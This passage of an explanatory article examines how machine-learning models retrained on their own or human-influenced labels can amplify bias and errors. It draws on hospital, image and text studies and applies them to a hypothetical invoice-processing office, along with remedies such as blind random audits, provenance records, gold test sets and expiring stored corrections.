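The researchers tested this with pictures of animals and vehicles, half of them dogs. They started with 50,000 correctly labelled pictures and added 5,000 per round for 90 rounds. When the model labelled 80 percent of the new pictures, the share it called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points. When it labelled half of them, the share rose by 0.3 points. Overall accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the model had more data. Accuracy and bias can therefore rise together, so an office that tracks only accuracy would miss the increase in bias.

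A test on photographs of activities such as cooking went much worse. In the categories Taori and Hashimoto examined, about 70 percent of the pictures had the label "female", but the first model gave that label to 90 percent. After 16 rounds, the share rose to 97 percent when the model labelled most of the new pictures and 95 percent when it labelled half. With a *δ* of 20 points, the formula's limits on growth are 100 points in the first case and 40 in the second, which are too high to be useful. The two tests differed mainly in how much the first model exaggerated.

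The office can't count its 1,500 exceptions as *m*, because the theorem requires people to label a representative sample, and only a random audit provides one. If the office audits 200 of the 8,500 invoices that go straight through, the ratio is 42.5, and even a *δ* of one point would allow growth of more than 40 points. Training on the 200 alone would make *k* zero and lower the limit to *δ*, but it would discard 8,300 mostly correct labels.

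#### Errors that grow with each update

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a harsher feedback loop with the records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays, 10 percent of which ended in death. In their scenario, doctors trust a model's prediction of death and switch the patient to palliative care. A patient who would have survived then dies, which makes the wrong prediction look right. To model this, they changed the label to "died" whenever the model wrongly predicted death, retrained the model and repeated the cycle. At the start, the model wrongly predicted death for 20 percent of survivors.

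That false positive rate rose with each update, but the increase did not show up in AUC (also called AUROC), the usual summary of performance. AUC stayed stable in one of the main tests because the patients remained in roughly the same order of risk while the model's dividing line between positive and negative predictions moved.

Adam and colleagues also compared updated models with one that was not updated after the 1990s. The model updated on clean labels did best. The model that was not updated did much worse, and one updated on contaminated labels did worse still. Retraining only on the past year's records was among the most harmful methods, although earlier research on the same hospital had recommended it for adapting to a new records system. An office faces the same conflict, because recent invoices show the current forms but more of their labels come from the software.

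The simulation's label errors are far more severe than those in the invented office. If 20 percent of survivors are falsely labeled as dead, there are 18 false deaths for every 10 real ones. In the office, 2.4 percent of records are wrong. The simulation is closer to the office's difficult supplier, where 40 percent of labels are wrong.

A follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), added data on incomes and credit risk and examined what makes the damage better or worse. One comparison bears on the choice between stricter thresholds and more audits. In one version, the model made false predictions for 20 percent of survivors, but a random half of those predictions never became labels. In another, a stricter threshold cut the rate to 10 percent, and all the false predictions became labels. Both versions began with about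 the same number of wrong labels, but the first deteriorated considerably less. Random correction removes some of the most confident errors, while a stricter threshold removes only those near the line. To match that experiment, the office would have to correct half of its silent failures, but an audit of 200 invoices corrects only three or four out of 150.

Simple models were also less affected than large ones when the error rate was high, because large models can memorise wrong labels. Standard methods that discourage memorising helped a good deal. The largest network in the study had four hidden layers, so the result is weak evidence of how current document models would behave. When the researchers kept all the old data, retraining frequency made no significant difference on the income data. When they discarded old data as they went, retraining more often did more harm.

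### Labels from reviewers

A reviewer's label is safer than a copy of the model's output, but because of automation bias it may not be independent of that output. If an office's reviewers did as well as the participants in the emissions study, they would correct 82 percent of misread digits, and the model could learn from those corrections. But they would also approve the wrong label for 69 of every 100 totals entered in a field meant for net amounts. By the halfway test, training on these labels would make the model better at reading digits but worse at applying the tax rule.

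Adam and colleagues' 2020 simulation suggests that scepticism about the model's output helps. The false positive rate rose more slowly when simulated doctors followed the model 50 to 90 percent of the time than when they always did. The doctors' own error rate mattered less than the model's. In another version, the doctors trusted the model less as its false positive rate on its original data rose. This worked for one type of model but failed for another, whose rising threshold made it look better on that data, so the doctors trusted it more.

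Averaging several reviewers' answers removes their random errors but can make a mistake they share more frequent. Suppose three in four clerks enter delivery charges in the wrong account. A label from one clerk chosen at random is wrong 75 percent of the time, while a majority vote of five is wrong about 90 percent of the time.

Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, examine systems in which the people who handle exceptions also supply all the training labels. In their model, each reviewer is always right about one group of cases and right half the time about the other. If three-quarters of the reviewers share the same weak group, a randomly chosen reviewer is right 87.5 percent of the time on one group and 62.5 percent on the other. Keswani and colleagues prove that training on the system's own decisions doesn't shrink this 25-point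 gap, because this training favors reviewers who agree with the answer the system already reached.

The paper then tests a remedy on 25,000 Twitter posts, which reviewers had to classify as offensive or not. The 40 reviewers were simulated; 30 knew mainly standard English and 10 knew mainly African-American English. Randomly chosen groups of five were right about 66 percent of the time on one dialect and 87 percent on the other. The paper gives the lower figure for standard English, but since most of the reviewers knew mainly standard English, they would do worse on African-American English, so the two labels appear to be swapped.

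The remedy first sends each post to reviewers known to understand its dialect. With two such reviewers identified per dialect, accuracy on the worse-served dialect was 72 percent, compared with about 70 percent for training without that information, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. Identifying more reviewers narrowed the gap further.

An office could test its clerks on a few dozen delivery charges with known answers and send invoices with such charges to those who get them right, but somebody must first know the right answers. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) make the same point about agreement among experts in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. Experts may agree because they know the answer or because they share a false belief, and the recorded decisions alone can't show which.

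### One bad correction, used many times

A system that stores past corrections can spread an error without any retraining. Suppose a clerk enters the delivery date as the invoice date on a furniture supplier's invoice, and the system applies this correction to the supplier's later invoices. If the supplier sends 20 invoices a month, one mistake produces 120 wrong dates in six months. Each new record agrees with the stored correction, so the correction looks increasingly reliable.

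Bakkali and Merimi (2026), in *Amnesia by Design, Memory By Necessity*, a survey of memory in document software, calculate how quickly such errors enter. Let *p*<sub>e</sub> be the chance that a new item is wrong and *p*<sub>c</sub> the chance that the check before storage accepts a wrong item. After *k* items, the chance that the memory contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub> *p*<sub>c</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup>.

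Suppose the office proposes 20 corrections a month, 5 percent are wrong, and an approver lets through a fifth of the wrong ones. After a year, the chance of at least one error in memory is 91 percent. If the approver let through only 2 percent, the chance would be 21 percent. A better check slows the rise, but unless it catches every error, the chance keeps moving towards 100 percent.

The formula makes the danger look more uniform than it is. Any large ledger also contains at least one error. In the first case, the office would expect two or three bad corrections a year, and the damage would depend on how many invoices each one affected and how long it remained in place. Bakkali and Merimi define a measure of this damage, Memory Harm, which compares a system's performance using a clean memory with its performance using its actual memory. They have not yet measured it on a working system.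 The formula also assumes that errors occur independently and that nobody removes them.

### Simulations, hospitals and invoices

Nearly all the evidence for these loops comes from simulations. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports another simulation, by Vaid and colleagues, in which retrained clinical models did worse than the originals in every scenario. Simulations can show that a mechanism works and which conditions strengthen it, but they can't establish how strong it is in practice, because the researchers choose how often people follow the model.

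Zillow, an American property website that publishes estimated house prices, is one case from outside the laboratory. According to Adam and colleagues (2022), a 2020 analysis by Malik found that the estimates amplified errors in house prices, especially by pushing prices up after overestimates.

The closest thing to a field measurement comes from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, where medical wards have used CHARTwatch since October 2020 to warn staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. A 2025 conference poster by Colacci, Adam and colleagues, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, examined whether the hospital could safely retrain CHARTwatch. The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed patient charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and more action followed the ones they agreed with. The researchers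 then simulated retraining under several assumptions about how often an alert prevents the deterioration. Of these, 10 percent was closest to what they had observed.

Each simulated retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2 points (0.02), but the losses added up with repetition. If each loss were the full 2 points, five retrainings would take the AUC from 0.80 to 0.70. The hospital data make the assumptions more realistic than in earlier studies, but the loss is still simulated. Two members of the team, Adam and Anna Goldenberg, had also worked on the earlier simulations.

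#### Treatment changes the outcome but not the page

CHARTwatch's problem is the opposite of the one in the palliative-care example. If an alert leads to treatment and the patient recovers, the correct warning looks like a false alarm in the data, so the system appears less accurate the more it helps. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes how a model can stay accurate after release because it causes the harm it predicts, and how a loss of accuracy can be a sign that it is helping. In *The early warning paradox*, Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) used data from King's College Hospital in London to show that evaluations of a new model can give paradoxical results if researchers ignore the effect of existing warning systems.

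In these cases, nobody can recover the missing label. Once the patient has been treated, examining the chart cannot prove what would have happened without treatment. *Validation is not enough* adds that hospital outcomes can take weeks or months to arrive and may by then partly reflect the model's influence.

A misread invoice is different because the correct amount is still on the page. If the software records $6,480 as $6,840, a clerk can open the file and correct the label at any time for about $2. This makes the loop in invoice reading much easier to break, provided the office keeps the original documents. For the same reason, the hospital figures can't serve as estimates for an accounts department. None of these studies measured how much an invoice system deteriorates when it learns from its own records.

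Some office decisions do resemble treatment. If the software rejects a genuine invoice as a duplicate, the supplier may give up and cancel it, and the records will then look as if the office never owed the money. An insurer that refuses a claim may never receive the documents that would have supported it. Checking the original page can't settle every question about these decisions, so the warnings from hospitals apply more directly.

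### Random cases labelled blind

The most direct remedy is to have people enter the data for a random audit sample of straight-through invoices without seeing the model's output. Every kind of invoice then has a chance of getting an independent label. Adam and colleagues (2022) propose a similar design for hospitals, in which doctors record an opinion before seeing the model's prediction and again just afterwards, for a random fraction of patients. The difference between the two opinions shows how much the prediction influences the doctors.

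At $2 each, 200 blind labels cost $400 a month and reveal three or four errors, or about $113 per error. Ordinary review costs $3,000 and yields 360 corrections, or about $8 each. Random labels are therefore an expensive source of training examples. They are mainly useful for measuring the real error rate on the straight-through route, which can't be measured from exceptions, however many there are.

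Checking a small sample can easily miss a single bad supplier. A clerk who misunderstands the tax rule will also enter the wrong amount whether or not the software suggests it, so the office needs a specialist, or at least a clear definition of the field.

### Reweighting

The office can then combine the random sample with the exceptions, weighting each group to match its share of all invoices. Each of the 200 audited invoices represents 42.5 straight-through ones, and each exception counts once. The weighted data then resemble the full 10,000 invoices, so hard cases are no longer over-represented.

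The calculation takes almost no effort, but it amplifies sampling error. The true number of silent failures is 150, but a sample that happened to contain one error would give an estimate of about 43, and one with six would give 255. A single typing mistake by the auditor would also count 42.5 times. Weighting does not correct the 90 wrong labels among the exceptions.

Chang and Wiens point out that estimates based on weights become unstable when some cases have a very small chance of being labeled. Their alternative fills each missing label with an estimated probability and adjusts it for how likely the case was to be tested. On artificial data and a sepsis task based on real patient records, this method reduced performance differences between groups while keeping overall performance competitive. It still can't learn about kinds of cases that nobody tests.

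### Records of where each label came from

An office can apply these remedies only if it knows how each value entered the ledger. It should record whether a clerk typed the value without seeing a suggestion, corrected a suggestion, approved a suggestion or never saw the invoice, along with the model version and confidence score. The office can then test on the values typed without a suggestion, train mainly on those and the corrections, and leave out or limit the rest. According to ACP Internist, the Vaid study similarly recommends tracking when predictions influence decisions, because most proposed remedies depend on that information. Google researchers also worried about translation software learning from its own translations on the web, and began to put a hidden mark in its output, according to Taori and Hashimoto.

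A few extra fields take little storage, but they may be hard to add to old software, and the missing information usually can't be recovered for past records. If last year's records don't distinguish values a person approved from values nobody saw, the office can only treat them all as doubtful. A label's recorded origin can also be misleading. If a clerk copies a bank account number from the record of the supplier's last invoice, the label appears to come from a person, even if the software misread that earlier invoice.

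### Removal of suspect labels

An alternative to collecting new labels is to delete doubtful ones. This helped Airbnb, which used a language model to filter out inconsistent feedback. Confident errors are harder to filter because they are consistent. Adam and colleagues (2022) tried three ways to find wrong labels. One looked for low confidence, and the other two estimated whether each example helped or harmed the model. On the income data, feedback errors were harder to find than random ones. On the credit data, none of the methods found feedback errors better than chance.

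In both studies, the cruder approach of dropping every case in which the model had predicted death worked best on the hospital data. In the 2020 study, even dropping positive cases at random worked better than dropping those with the lowest confidence. Giving less weight to examples that conflicted with a small clean set also worked well, but it slowed learning when there was no feedback problem to fix.

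For the invoice office, the crude approach means leaving all 8,500 straight-through records out of training. This removes 150 wrong labels but also 8,350 right ones, and leaves the model with too few ordinary invoices. The office can partly make up for this by keeping its original, carefully labelled documents in every round of training. Colacci and colleagues likewise found that removing patients who had an alert but no deterioration may help, though some of those alerts were genuine false alarms that the model could have learned from.

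Because the office still has the pages, it can often do better than deleting a disputed record. If a second model disagrees with an old record, a clerk can check the invoice to see which is right.

### A fixed gold set

A gold set keeps the loop's errors out of the test. With one, the perfect model would not have looked worse, as it did when tested against the office's own records. A gold set also catches errors that two versions share, such as reading the plumber's invoice number as 1088.

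Building a set of 500 invoices with two blind readings each would cost about $2,000 at $2 per reading, plus the time to settle differences. The set's weakness is that it ages. Voidly (2026), which forecasts incidents by country, tested each weekly update on a fixed set of 1,462 past cases. In May 2026 a new model scored 0.491 on a 0-to-1 measure that penalises both missed incidents and false alarms, while the old one scored 0.802. The automatic check rejected that update and the next two, so the old model stayed in use for 33 days.

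Voidly traced the problem to a change in the data. The share of cases close to an incident had been about 2 percent through 2025 but reached 60 to 79 percent in March and April 2026. The test set no longer resembled the data the new models had learned from. Scores on the old test can't show which model would have done better on current cases.

An office can reduce this problem by adding a dated batch of new invoices every few months and reporting results for each batch separately. The old batches show whether an update has broken something that used to work, and the new ones show whether the system can read current forms. Neither will expose a misunderstanding that the clerks share with the experts who set the answers.

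### Expiry dates for stored corrections

A stored correction should expire after a set time unless somebody confirms it. If a supplier sends 20 invoices a month and each error costs $40, a bad correction left in place for a year would cause 240 errors and cost $9,600. With a three-month limit, it would cause 60 errors and cost $2,400. Rechecking 240 stored corrections four times a year would cost $1,920, so the policy would pay for itself if it caught one such bad correction a year. The person doing the recheck should read a new invoice without seeing the stored correction.

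Time limits can also remove good corrections. If a supplier bills once a year, a shorter limit would remove its correction before the next invoice arrived, so a limit on the number of uses may suit it better. Some corrections also need a start date. Bakkali and Merimi give the example of a contract amendment, which replaces the earlier clause only after it takes effect. They would also keep two conflicting items if they apply to different circumstances, or send the conflict to a person, instead of always overwriting the older item.

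Deleting the entry may not remove its influence. If the system has combined the correction with others into a general rule, somebody has to rebuild the rule without it. If the office has used the resulting records for training, it also has to retrain the model. The 60 wrong dates remain in the ledger until a clerk fixes them, and until then the model can learn the same mistake again in the next round of training.
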